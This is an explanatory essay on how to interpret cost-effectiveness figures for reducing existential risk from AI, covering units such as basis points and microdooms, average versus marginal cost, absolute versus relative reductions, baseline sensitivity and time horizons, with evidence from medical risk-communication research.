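# Average or marginal, absolute or relative: how to read claims about the cost of reducing AI risk

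## What a figure for the cost of reducing risk says

The cost-effectiveness of AI risk reduction is how much a given sum of money lowers the probability that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. The money pays for AI safety work, which ranges from work on laws and institutions to technical research on making AI systems do what their developers intend. Donors, grantmakers and researchers estimate cost-effectiveness to choose between projects, or between AI and other causes such as pandemic preparedness. They usually express it in dollars for each hundredth of a percentage point by which the probability falls.

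A figure for the cost of reducing risk depends on four quantities: the baseline risk, the change the work makes to that risk, the amount the work costs, and the period over which the risk runs. The baseline risk is the probability of catastrophe if nobody does the work. If an author leaves any of the four vague, the figure can be wrong by a factor of ten without any reader noticing.

### The risk and the change in it

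Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a comparably bad, permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) follows the philosopher Toby Ord, who counts extinction and any unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive, and contrasts this with Nick Bostrom's definition, which covers all intelligent life that originates on Earth. Shulman and Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that a disaster does not qualify if humanity recovers from it, even after many millennia. Ord therefore puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war over the next hundred years at about 5%, but the existential risk from nuclear war at only 1 in 1,000.

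In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) finds it not completely clear what the notion amounts to, and asks among other things whether a catastrophe should count as existential because of how the future turns out or because of how its prospects looked at the time. Some of these ambiguities affect cost estimates. Someone who includes a permanent worldwide dictatorship starts from a larger risk than someone who includes only extinction, and may credit the same project with a larger reduction.

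People in the field often call their own estimate of the baseline "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists several: about 20% from Elon Musk, 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, 10–20% from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Some people who quote such numbers mean only extinction, while others include collapse of civilisation or loss of human control over society.

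The change in the risk is harder to picture than the risk itself, because it compares the world in which somebody does the work with the world in which nobody does, rather than this year with last year. Shulman and Thornley argue that the US government could, for less than $400 billion over a decade, lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, whether through nuclear war, a pandemic or AI, so their figure does not measure existential risk. To explain the 0.1, they ask the reader to imagine an enormous set of worlds like ours that differ in whatever we are uncertain about, with each possibility appearing as often as the evidence suggests it should. They claim that the spending would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand of those worlds.

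### Units and conversions

A basis point, a term from finance, is one hundredth of a percentage point of probability, or one world in 10,000. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million reduction in existential risk, so 100 microdooms make a basis point. Some authors instead quote dollars per world saved, which is what it would cost to reduce the probability of catastrophe from 100% to zero if every part of the reduction cost the same. This figure is an exchange rate rather than the price of something on offer, and it converts as follows.

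| Unit | Fall in probability | Price at $200 trillion per world saved |
|---|---|---|
| World saved | 100 percentage points | $200 trillion |
| Percentage point | 1 percentage point | $2 trillion |
| Basis point | 0.01 percentage points | $20 billion |
| Microdoom | 0.0001 percentage points | $200 million |

Sempere (2026) attributes the $200 trillion figure to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, whose researcher Ajeya Cotra mentioned it in an interview. Sempere wrote his review, *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, some years before he published it.

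In symbols, let p₀ be the baseline risk, p₁ the risk once somebody has done the work, and C the cost, with both risks written as fractions of one. Then:

- absolute reduction = p₀ − p₁
- relative reduction = (p₀ − p₁) / p₀
- dollars per world saved = C / (p₀ − p₁)
- dollars per basis point = C / (10,000 × (p₀ − p₁))

Both prices use the absolute fall in risk, regardless of the level it starts from. A fall from 90% to 89% and a fall from 2% to 1% each count as 100 basis points, although the first removes a ninetieth of the risk and the second removes half.

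Some authors invert the figure and quote basis points per million dollars. This is harmless with a single number but not with an uncertain one because, as Sempere notes, the mean of an inverted distribution is generally not the inverse of the mean. Suppose a project is equally likely to cost $1 million or $10 million per basis point. The average cost is $5.5 million per basis point. But a donor who gives $10 million gets ten basis points in the first case and one in the second. That averages 5.5 basis points, or about $1.8 million per basis point. The second calculation is the relevant one for a donor with a fixed sum to spend.

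### One field, four figures

Suppose a field has spent $1 billion on reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI this century. The risk is now 10%, and would have been 12% without that spending. The next $100 million would lower it to 9.95%. These figures are invented.

The first $1 billion lowered the risk from 12% to 10%. That is a drop of two percentage points, or 200 basis points (20,000 microdooms), at an average cost of $5 million per basis point, and it removed a sixth of the original risk. The next $100 million lowers the risk by 0.05 percentage points, or five basis points, at $20 million each. This removes 0.5% of the remaining risk.

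| | Price of an absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|
| The $1 billion already spent | $5 million per basis point | Cut the risk by a sixth |
| The next $100 million | $20 million per basis point | Removes 0.5% of the remaining risk |

All four descriptions are true. The first row gives average cost-effectiveness, which is total risk reduction divided by total spending. The second gives marginal cost-effectiveness, which is the reduction that one more dollar buys at the present level of effort, approximated here by the next $100 million. The columns differ because an absolute reduction is measured in percentage points, while a relative reduction is a share of the initial risk.

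A donor with $100 million to give this year needs the marginal figure of $20 million per basis point, and can compare it with the price of a basis point in, say, biosecurity. Using the average by mistake would make the gift seem to buy 20 basis points when it would buy five. The average is useful for judging whether building the field was a good idea, or whether to build a similar one from nothing for some other danger. A government wondering whether AI risk responds to effort at all might care most that the field reduced that risk by a sixth.

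The last figure, 0.5% of the remaining risk, is useful to a reader who accepts the account of what the work does but not the 10% estimate of that risk. If she thinks the remaining risk is 2%, then 0.5% of it is one basis point, and her price per basis point is $100 million instead of $20 million. She has to assume that the work would remove the same share of a smaller risk, which may be false.

Comparisons across the table are the most misleading. "A sixth" is more than thirty times "0.5%", but it describes the effect of ten times as much money. Per $100 million, the early spending removed on average 1.67% of the original risk, a little over three times the share of the remaining risk that the next $100 million removes. In basis points, the ratio is exactly four. The ratios differ because the percentages are shares of different starting risks, 12% for the early spending and 10% for the next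 $100 million.

### Who makes these estimates

Many of the public estimates come from the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find where money or effort does the most good. One example is GiveWell, which recommends charities, mostly in global health, based on detailed cost-effectiveness estimates. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (September 2025) asked whether anyone had published similar estimates for AI safety charities. Trazzi wanted claims such as that giving $10 million to some organisation would reduce the risk of AI causing extinction by 2035 by 0.01–0.1%.

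That request gives a sum, a risk and a date, which is more than many claims give, but it doesn't specify whether its percentages are absolute or relative. The price is $1 million to $10 million per basis point if they are percentage points, and ten times as high if they are shares of a 10% baseline. Trazzi probably meant percentage points, but the wording doesn't settle it. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* puts a dollar value on reducing risks that participants in a forecasting tournament had estimated. It avoids the ambiguity by specifying a reduction of "1% (not one percentage point)". On a 10% risk, those also differ by a factor of ten.

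Professional grantmakers make similar estimates, mostly in private. An adviser at Longview Philanthropy, which helps people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, replied to Trazzi that Longview uses cost-effectiveness estimates and looks for the best opportunities for the marginal donor. That approach belongs in the bottom row of the table. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) makes the same kind of argument for giving money to part-time grantmakers, claiming that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional's last $100,000. The professional could still be better on average, since a grantmaker who has already funded the best projects in view must move on to weaker ones.

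People choosing a career ask the same question about their working lives instead of a donation. Hazem (2026) wrote *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* as a first-year university student weighing safety research against starting companies and giving the proceeds away, and could find only one earlier attempt at the calculation. A professional forecaster's corrections have since undermined some of the inputs, so the totals are best not relied on. Such estimates are usually in microdooms, because one person's share of any plausible reduction in risk is a small fraction of a basis point.

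Governments face a different test, which is whether a reduction in risk is worth more than it costs. Shulman and Thornley calculate that their 0.1-point reduction is worth at least $646 billion to Americans, even if each life counts for only $7 million and benefits a decade away are discounted by 7% a year. Their package passes the test because it costs less than $400 billion. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, makes a similar argument about AI alone. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. Both arguments concern what a reduction is worth. A programme can be well worth its cost and still be a poor buy if something else would achieve the same reduction for a hundredth of the money.

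### Judgements, not measurements

Nobody has measured any of the probabilities in these calculations. Axios reports that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity, and quotes Hinton describing such numbers, presumably including his own, as a "gut feeling". The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a minister's lecture, treats the problem as Knightian uncertainty, an older economic category in which nobody can specify the probabilities as an actuary would. There is no record of past human extinctions from which to calculate the odds, as an insurer can do with house fires.

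The change in the risk is, if anything, harder to estimate than the baseline risk. A randomised trial would need several copies of the world, some with the work and some without, so Sempere rates trials as impossible. At most, one could study an intermediate outcome, for example by comparing applicants whom a training fellowship only just accepted with those it only just rejected. That would show whether the fellowship produces researchers, but how much risk a researcher removes would still be a guess. Hazem needed that figure and found that nobody had measured it. Whether the work reduces risk at all is also open to dispute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, replied to the student that the difficulty lies in having any positive effect, since work that exaggerates progress can do harm.

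Even total spending is uncertain, because it depends on who belongs to the field, and Sempere allowed for anything between 300 and 10,000 people.

Michael Dickens, answering Trazzi, said that anyone making an estimate would have to invent some of the inputs, that readers would disagree widely about them, and that changing them would radically change the results. He nonetheless thinks people should make more such estimates. In the same discussion, Neel Nanda suggested that authors first state their assumptions and then estimate what an extra million dollars would do if those assumptions held. This seems the right way to read the existing figures too, because a price per basis point depends on somebody's beliefs about AI, research and the people doing it. Readers can check the arithmetic and whether the beliefs are consistent with each other, but they cannot check the price against an observed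 result.

The published prices vary widely. Sempere's median is about $27 million per basis point for the AI safety community as a whole. The same review lists the researcher Linch Zhang's figure of $100 million to $1 billion. It also lists Cotra's figure of $200 trillion per world, which is $20 billion per basis point, more than 700 times Sempere's median.

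## Relative and absolute reductions in risk

A donor cannot price a relative reduction until somebody supplies a baseline risk. The conversion is a single multiplication:

absolute reduction = baseline risk × relative reduction

Cutting a risk by a tenth lowers it by 100 basis points if it starts at 10%, but by only 10 if it starts at 1%. A reader can quickly test whether a claimed absolute reduction is believable by dividing it by the starting risk, which gives the relative reduction. For example, a charity might say that $10 million would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. To accept this, a reader who puts the risk at 10% has to believe that the money would remove a hundredth of it, while a reader who puts it at 0.2% has to believe that the money would remove half.

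Relative reductions can't simply be added together, because each project reduces only the risk that the others leave. If a risk starts at 10% and two projects each remove a tenth of what remains, it falls to 9% and then to 8.1%. Fifty projects that each remove 2% of the remaining risk leave about 36% of the original.

Relative reductions are also a poor way to compare different dangers. Ord puts the existential risk over roughly the next century at about 10% from AI, 3% from pandemics and other biological threats, and 0.1% from nuclear war. On these estimates, removing 1% of the risk from each would lower existential risk by 10 basis points for AI, 3 for biological threats and 0.1 for nuclear war.

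### One claim at four baselines

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that what matters most about our actions today is their effect on the far future. To show that we can affect it, they estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avoid catastrophe in at least 1% of the scenarios where AI would otherwise cause one. This is a relative reduction. They put the baseline risk of such a catastrophe at 0.1% over the coming century, which they call highly conservative because expert estimates tend to fall between 1% and 10%. The absolute reduction is therefore at least 1% of 0.1%, which is 0.001 percentage points, or a tenth of a basis point. These figures come from the 2021 working paper; the essay was later included in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025).

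A reader who accepts the 1% and substitutes another baseline gets a very different price.

| Baseline risk | Absolute reduction from $1 billion | Price per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 basis points | $10 billion |
| 1% | 1 basis point | $1 billion |
| 10% | 10 basis points | $100 million |
| 50% | 50 basis points | $20 million |

The top and bottom prices differ by a factor of 500, although everyone in the table agrees about what the money does.

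The low baseline does not weaken the essay's argument that AI work does more good than malaria nets, which save about 0.025 lives per $100. On Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious guess about the size of the future, 100 trillion lives, $100 of AI work does as much good as saving 100 people. That is 4,000 times as much good as nets do, and a higher baseline would only widen the gap. But the low baseline matters to a donor choosing between AI and biosecurity. The 0.1% and the 1% are both minimums, so $10 billion is the most that a basis point should cost on Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions. Comparing that maximum with somebody else's best guess would be a mistake.

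Restating the claim in absolute form can hide this. Thornley's *Summary*, a short guide to the essay, gives the effect of the $1 billion as a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing catastrophe. This is correct and easier to compare with other figures, but a reader who thinks the risk is 10% can't tell from it that, on the original reasoning, she should multiply the figure by 100.

The essay's pandemic example is even more sensitive to the baseline. Greaves and MacAskill borrow an estimate that $250 billion spent on health systems would remove at least 1% of the risk of an extinction-level pandemic this century. Published estimates of that risk ran from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50, and they average the lower ones to get about 1 in 22,000. At that baseline, removing one basis point of risk costs about $55 trillion. With Ord's 3% as the baseline, the same spending removes three basis points of risk,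 at about $83 billion each.

### A 1% that could mean either

It is sometimes unclear whether an estimated reduction in risk is absolute or relative. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, estimated some years ago that another $100 million a year could reduce AI risk by 1%. A member of the effective altruism movement later used this estimate in a table of what it costs to save a life, counting only people alive today. They noted that it was unclear which kind of reduction the 1% was, and treated it as relative because they found that reading more reasonable.

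The calculation assumes that the spending lasts 30 years, for a total of $3 billion. It uses Ord's 10% as the baseline risk and assumes that the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people in the world. Removing 1% of that risk saves 8 million lives in expectation, at $375 each. If the 1% meant a full percentage point, the same spending would save 80 million lives, at $37.50 each. The cost per basis point is $300 million on the relative reading and $30 million on the absolute one.

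The two readings also respond differently to a change of baseline.

| Baseline risk | Cost per life if the 1% is relative | Cost per life if the 1% is absolute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $37,500 | Impossible: the cut exceeds the risk |
| 1% | $3,750 | $37.50, with the whole risk gone |
| 10% | $375 | $37.50 |
| 50% | $75 | $37.50 |

In the original table, animal welfare work costs about $450 for the equivalent of one human life, and global health charities cost about $4,500 per life. If AI work costs $375 per life, it is only slightly more cost-effective than animal welfare work, and the author concludes that without counting future generations, the case for putting existential risk first is far from obvious. If AI work costs $37.50, it is 12 times as cost-effective as animal welfare work and 120 times as cost-effective as global health, and that conclusion looks much weaker, at least for AI.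 On the relative reading, the comparison also depends on the baseline risk, and anyone who puts that risk below about 0.8% should find global health a cheaper way than AI work to save people now alive.

Several of the inputs are rough. The 30 years is a guess, and the table's entry for existential risk in general comes from a funding threshold instead of a cost estimate. People can at least argue about how long the spending would have to last, but no research on AI would settle what 80,000 Hours meant by 1%.

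### How the wording changes decisions

Medical researchers have studied the effect of this wording for decades, because the benefit of any drug that prevents illness can be stated as a relative or an absolute reduction in risk. *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a 2011 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, pooled 35 studies with 83 comparisons.

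People judged a benefit to be 0.41 standard deviations larger (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.79) when they saw it in relative rather than absolute form, and found it 0.66 standard deviations more persuasive (0.51 to 0.81). If the responses follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.66 means that the average person shown the relative figure was more persuaded than about three-quarters of those shown the absolute one. The relative figure did not detectably improve understanding. Health professionals were as susceptible to the difference in presentation as patients.

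A large randomised trial appeared after the review's search had ended. In *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009) asked 2,978 people online to imagine that they had high cholesterol and that a doctor had offered them statins. The pills would cost $50 a month and lower their ten-year risk of heart disease by 30%, from 6% to about 4.2%. Each participant saw the benefit in one of six formats, chosen at random. Of those who saw the relative reduction, 74% chose the pills, compared with 51% to 56% in the five groups that saw some form of absolute figure.

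Carling and colleagues also asked participants beforehand how much they minded heart disease, the cost and the daily pill. The relative figure raised acceptance by about 20 percentage points both among people who cared a lot about heart disease and among those who cared less. A lack of education is unlikely to explain the effect, because the participants were unusually well educated: 63% reported at least 17 years of schooling.

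Two less rigorous studies had similar results. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well* (Hagström, Gunnarsson and Rosenfeld, 2013) reports a survey of 145 Swedish family doctors attending lectures. 68% said they would take a drug that cut their ten-year risk of cardiovascular death by 50%, but only 18% would take one that raised their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, which is the same benefit. However, the doctors always heard the relative version first, and the second version not only gave absolute figures but also replaced the risk of dying with the chance of survival. In *Communicating Absolute Fracture Risk Reduction and the Acceptance of Treatment for Osteoporosis*, participants saw the relative benefit of treatment and then the absolute benefit, and 23.7% withdrew their earlier acceptance. A low baseline risk was the best predictor of a change of mind.

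Those last participants were behaving sensibly. A drug that halves the risk of fracture does little for somebody who was unlikely to have one, and the participants could not work out how little until they saw the absolute figure. The Swedish doctors had the same problem, because the question that used a relative figure did not include the baseline risk. Relative figures may be persuasive partly because readers assume a baseline that is too high.

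Donors probably react similarly when they read that a project would remove 1% of AI risk, but these studies are only indirect evidence of that. They concern pills, none of the studies in the Cochrane review involved policymakers, and none of its comparisons measured what people did afterwards. A donor to AI safety could also assume the wrong baseline much more easily than a patient, whose doctor can look up the risk of a heart attack.

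### What a reduction is worth

In an online discussion of how much donors should be willing to pay for a reduction of 0.01 percentage points, one participant nonetheless argued for starting from the relative effect. Let N be the number of people, r the baseline risk and δ the share of that risk that a project removes. In expectation, rN people die without the project and (1 − δ)rN die with it, so the project saves δrN lives. A donor should pay up to whatever those lives are worth. The participant thought this made more sense than fixing a sum for each 0.01 percentage points and then looking for projects that cost less.

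Suppose a donor values a life at $4,500 because saving one through global health charities costs that much. A project that removes 1% of a 10% risk saves 8 million lives in expectation, which is worth $36 billion to her. If the baseline risk is 1%, the same relative reduction is worth $3.6 billion, and if it is 0.1%, $360 million. If the project costs $1 billion, as in Greaves and MacAskill's example, she should fund it at the two higher baselines but not at the lowest.

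The person who had asked the question objected that cost is not value, and that the movement has far less money than such valuations imply. The reply was that a donor with a limited budget should spread it across causes to do the most good in total. That seems right, but it weakens the case against a price per basis point. The product δr is the absolute reduction, so both methods value a project by the same quantity, and a donor with limited money also needs a maximum price to pay for it. The proposal's benefit is that it separates a judgement about the project, δ, from a judgement about the world, r.

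### What stays constant when the baseline changes

Separating δ from r helps only if δ stays the same when r changes. Statisticians face this problem whenever they apply a trial's results to a new group of patients. Huitfeldt, Goldstein and Swanson (2016), in *The choice of effect measure for binary outcomes*, imagine a drug that raises the risk of a side effect from 2% to 3% in a trial. Doctors now want to give it to people whose risk without the drug is 10%. Four assumptions about the drug's effect fit the trial equally well but lead to different predictions for these people. If the drug adds one percentage point to the risk, their risk becomes 11%. If it multiplies the risk by 1.5, their risk becomes 15%. If it multiplies the odds by a constant, their risk becomes 14.4%, and if it reduces the chance of avoiding the side effect by a constant proportion, their risk becomes 10.9%.

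The table below does the same for AI. It takes work that would lower the risk from 10% to 9% and shows how many basis points it would take off the risk at other baselines, depending on what stays constant.

| Baseline risk | Same share of the risk removed | Same fall in percentage points | Same shift in log-odds | Same proportional rise in the chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | Impossible | 1.1 | Impossible |
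| 1% | 10 | 100 | 11 | Impossible |
| 10% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 500 | 100 | 291 | 56 |
| 90% | 900 | 100 | 110 | 11 |
| 99% | 990 | 100 | 12 | 1.1 |

**A constant share of the risk.** If a given sum removes the same share of the risk whatever the starting level, the more pessimistic someone is, the more she should value the work. Someone who puts the risk at 50% should expect five times as much risk reduction for her money as someone who puts it at 10%. Huitfeldt and colleagues show that this assumption holds for a preventive treatment when the treatment never causes the illness and prevents the same fraction of the cases that would otherwise occur in both groups being compared. Greaves and MacAskill's claim has the same form, with scenarios in place of patients. The assumption is less plausible when the estimated risk is very high. On Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99%, removing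 1% of the risk for $1 billion would raise the chance of survival from 0.01% to about 1%, a hundredfold improvement. Someone that sure of disaster presumably doesn't think $1 billion could improve the odds that much.

A project cannot reduce risk by **a constant number of percentage points** at every baseline, since it cannot remove more risk than there is. But the assumption is reasonable when people agree about the danger a project addresses and disagree only about separate ones. Suppose two people both think there is a 2% chance of a catastrophe that begins with a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen, and that a project would halve it. Both would then expect the project to reduce risk by 100 basis points, even if they disagree about whether AI systems might seize power, provided that the two disasters would not both have happened in the same world.

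**A constant shift in log-odds.** The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 10% risk has odds of 1 to 9. Log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Shifting them by a fixed amount multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, which is about 0.89 for a fall from 10% to 9%. If θ is the factor and p₀ the baseline, the new risk p₁ follows from a formula that *A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures* (2025) lists among the standard ways of expressing an effect:

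p₁ = θp₀ / (1 − p₀ + θp₀)

For a small shift, the absolute reduction is roughly the size of the shift multiplied by p₀(1 − p₀). That product is largest when p₀ is 50% and shrinks towards zero as p₀ approaches 0% or 100%.

Intuitively, survival depends on many things going right together. One more contribution matters most when the outcome is uncertain, and seldom changes it when nearly all of those things will go right or nearly all will go wrong. Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009), in *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment*, hypothesized a similar curve for medicine, in which patients at moderate risk gain the most from treatment and those at low or high risk gain less. They observed that no theory supported either a constant relative risk or a constant odds ratio.

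In 2022 Yudkowsky proposed that people working on AI risk measure their progress by the log-odds of human survival. On that scale, raising the chance of survival from 0.01% to 0.02% counts for about as much as raising it from a third to a half, because each change doubles the odds. The scale is convenient for someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain but still wants to tell useful work from useless work. It is a bad guide to spending unless one converts the log-odds back to probabilities, because the first change adds one basis point to the chance of survival and the second adds nearly 1,700.

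For most readers, the choice between assuming a constant share and a constant shift in log-odds matters less than it might seem. The two give nearly the same results when the baseline risk is below about 10%. If Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion always removes 1% of the risk, it reduces a 10% risk by 10 basis points. If the shift in log-odds is constant instead, it reduces that risk by nine. At a 50% baseline, the reductions are 50 and 25 basis points. The gap becomes extreme only near certainty, with reductions of 99 basis points and one at a 99% baseline.

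### Counting the living or the dead

The last column of the table also shows a relative effect, but relative to the chance of survival. Lowering the risk from 10% to 9% removes a tenth of the risk and raises the chance of survival from 90% to 91%, an improvement of just over 1%. Both descriptions are correct, but they give opposite results when applied to a different starting risk. A pessimist should value the work more than an optimist does if she assumes that it always removes a tenth of the risk, but less if she assumes that it always improves the chance of survival by the same proportion.

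In *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023) show the difference by re-examining patient data on drugs for high blood pressure. Treatment multiplied the risk of stroke by 0.6 both in people at low risk, about 15 in 1,000 over five years, and in people at much higher risk, about 200 in 1,000. The relative effect on strokes was therefore constant, but the chance of staying free of a stroke improved, in relative terms, by 1% in the low-risk group and by 10% in the high-risk group. In absolute terms, the drugs lowered the risk of stroke by 0.6 percentage points in the low-risk group and eight in the high-risk group, so doctors had to treat 167 low-risk patients, but only 13 high-risk ones, to prevent one stroke.

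Colnet and colleagues use Russian roulette to suggest a way to choose. Playing can only harm people who would otherwise have lived, so it reduces everyone's chance of survival by the same proportion, however ill they were beforehand. For something harmful, then, it makes sense to hold the proportional effect on survival constant. A beneficial treatment can only help people who would otherwise have fallen ill, so it makes sense to hold its proportional effect on risk constant. By this reasoning, we should assume that safety research removes a constant share of the risk, and that anything that makes AI more dangerous reduces the chance of survival by a constant proportion.

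There is an exception when a pessimist's extra risk comes from dangers that the work does not address. Suppose two people agree that a flaw in AI systems has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a project would fix it. One sees no other danger, so he estimates that the project reduces total risk by 200 basis points. The other thinks there is also an independent 90% chance that something else causes a catastrophe. Fixing the flaw would not help in those cases, so she estimates a reduction of only 20 basis points. Both estimates imply the same proportional rise in the chance of survival.

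### Whether relative effects carry over

These assumptions can be tested on thousands of medical treatments, and relative effects do usually carry over to new settings better than absolute ones. *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes* (Zhao, Slate and colleagues, 2022) examined 64,929 meta-analyses from Cochrane reviews, each of which pools several studies of one treatment, and measured how much the results differed between studies beyond what chance would produce. Absolute differences varied noticeably more than relative risks or odds ratios in about 40% of the meta-analyses, and noticeably less in only 10–15%. Zhao and colleagues present this only as supporting evidence, because the usual measure of variation is unreliable when studies are few or events are rare.

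Relative effects carry over better than absolute ones, but they can still vary with baseline risk. Another group of researchers sorted the studies in 27,692 meta-analyses by the patients' baseline risk and checked whether the relative effect changed with it. The change was statistically significant in 12–25% of the meta-analyses, depending on the method. Some researchers have wanted odds ratios, the medical counterpart of a shift in log-odds, to replace relative risks altogether. In response, Xiao, Chu and colleagues (2021) analysed 20,198 meta-analyses in *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"* and concluded that neither measure is universally portable and that which one does better depends on the setting. They recommend reporting how an effect varies with the baseline.

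For AI, this supports assuming, as a starting point, that the same work reduces risk by the same proportion whatever the baseline, particularly when comparing people whose baseline estimates are all fairly low. The assumption is weaker when people disagree about the nature of the problem, as they often do with AI risk, than when it is applied to groups of patients who have the same disease but different levels of risk. A pessimist about AI may believe both that catastrophe is more likely and that the problem is harder to fix, and so expect the same work to achieve a smaller relative reduction.

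The same thing can happen within one person's uncertainty. Suppose someone thinks an easy case and a hard case are equally likely. In the easy case, the baseline risk is 1% and a project removes 10% of it, a reduction of 10 basis points. In the hard case, the baseline is 50% and the project removes 0.5% of it, a reduction of 25 basis points. The expected reduction is 17.5 basis points. If she instead multiplies the average baseline (25.5%) by the average relative reduction (5.25%), she gets 134 basis points, nearly eight times too many. Absolute reductions can be averaged across possibilities, weighted by how likely each one is, but multiplying a typical p(doom) by a typical relative reduction gives the wrong answer unless the two are uncorrelated.

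Harmful side effects cause a further problem, because they violate the condition that Huitfeldt and colleagues set for a constant relative effect. Yudkowsky's warning that safety work can do damage suggests this could happen. Suppose a $1 billion programme prevents 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen, but also causes a catastrophe in 0.1% of the worlds that would otherwise have been safe, perhaps by making developers overconfident. At a baseline risk of 50%, it prevents 50 basis points of risk and adds five, so a basis point of net reduction costs about $22 million. At 10%, it prevents ten and adds nine, so a basis point costs $1 billion. Below about 9%, the programme does more harm than good. Someone who puts the risk at 5% should therefore want to stop a programme that someone who puts it at 50% would be right to fund, even though both accept the 1% and 0.1% figures.

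## The period a reduction covers and the other risks around it

Even when the baseline is known, a reduction of one basis point means little unless we also know the period the risk covers. Ord puts total existential risk over roughly the next hundred years at 1 in 6. Spread evenly, that is about 0.18% a year, and if that rate continued for a thousand years, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 84%. The same danger can be described by its annual risk, its century risk or its cumulative risk (the chance of a catastrophe at any time up to some distant date), and lowering each of these by one basis point is a different achievement.

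| What falls by one basis point | What this means for a century risk of 1 in 6 |
|---|---|
| This century's risk | It falls by 1 basis point |
| The risk in each of the next 100 years | It falls by about 84 basis points |
| Cumulative risk | It must fall by 1/S basis points, if later risks stay the same |

Here S is the chance that humanity, having survived this century, also survives every later one up to the chosen date. If r is this century's risk, the chance of surviving to that date is (1 − r) × S, so lowering r by one basis point raises that chance by only S basis points. If S is a half, lowering cumulative risk by one basis point requires lowering this century's risk by two basis points. If S is 1 in 1,000, it requires lowering this century's risk by 1,000 basis points.

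In the 2021 online discussion of what donors should pay for 0.01% of existential risk, the person asking settled on a period of a hundred years only after another participant asked about it. Sempere estimated the value of the reduction, rather than its cost, under two readings. Sempere valued a single cut of one basis point in the century's risk at between $99 billion and $330 trillion, and a cut of one basis point in every year's risk at between $16 trillion and $3,800 trillion. The low end of the second range is about 160 times that of the first, and the high end is about 12 times.

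Sempere also noted that the same cut in annual risk is worth far more when little risk remains. If the annual risk is constant, humanity's expected future in years is roughly one divided by that risk. Cutting the risk from 0.02% to 0.01% a year extends that future from 5,000 years to 10,000, while cutting it from 3% to 2.99% adds about six weeks.

### If the danger never recedes

Bostrom argued that if Earth can support 10¹⁶ future lives, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad (2023) replies in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that this multiplication works only for cumulative risk, which people today can do little about.

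His argument starts from a constant risk of r per century. Humanity then survives N centuries with probability (1 − r)^N. At 1 in 6, the chance of surviving 50 centuries is already down to about one basis point, and the chance of surviving the billion years in Bostrom's example, or ten million centuries, is effectively zero. To raise that chance by one basis point, somebody has to bring it up to at least one basis point:

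(1 − r)^10,000,000 ≥ 0.0001

This holds only if r averages less than about 0.9 in a million, roughly 180,000 times lower than 1 in 6, over ten million centuries. Bostrom's example uses a much smaller reduction but still requires a risk almost as low. The exact figure is 1.8 in a million per century, though Thorstad gives 1.6. A seemingly tiny reduction in cumulative risk therefore requires an enormous reduction in the risk per century.

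A donor can plausibly buy a cut in this century's risk, and *High risk, low reward*, another paper by the same philosopher, works out its value. Suppose that each century of human life is worth v and the risk per century stays at r. Surviving the present century is worth v/r in expectation, which is five centuries of human life if r is 20% and a thousand if r is 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by one basis point is worth a ten-thousandth of v/r, so it is worth 200 times as much to someone who thinks r is 0.1% as to someone who thinks it is 20%.

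Someone who thinks the risk is high, and that work removes a constant share of it, expects to get more basis points of reduction for her money. But if she also thinks the risk will stay high permanently, each basis point is worth less to her, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% this century is worth as much as halving it from 2% to 1%. Removing a tenth of a 20% risk in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of one century of human life.

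### An average used as a marginal value

A charity evaluator used this reasoning to work out what donors should pay. On its smallest estimate of the future, humanity could last another 800,000 years, with 100 trillion lives lived in that time. One basis point of cumulative risk is then worth 10 billion lives, or £50 trillion at the evaluator's value of £5,000 per life saved. To have a 0.01% chance of lasting all 8,000 centuries, humanity would need to lower the risk per century from 1 in 6 to about 11 in 10,000, a fall of 1,656 basis points. The evaluator divided £50 trillion by 1,656 to get about £30 billion for each basis point cut from the risk per century.

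The division assigns the same value to each of the 1,656 basis points, but some are much more useful than others. The risk also has to fall by all 1,656 basis points in each of the 8,000 centuries.

| Fall in every century's risk, per 10,000 | Chance of surviving 8,000 centuries | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| From 1,667 to 1,666 | Effectively zero before and after | None to speak of |
| From 12 to 11 | From 0.7 to 1.5 basis points | 0.8 basis points |
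| From 11 to 10 | From 1.5 to 3.3 basis points | 1.8 basis points |
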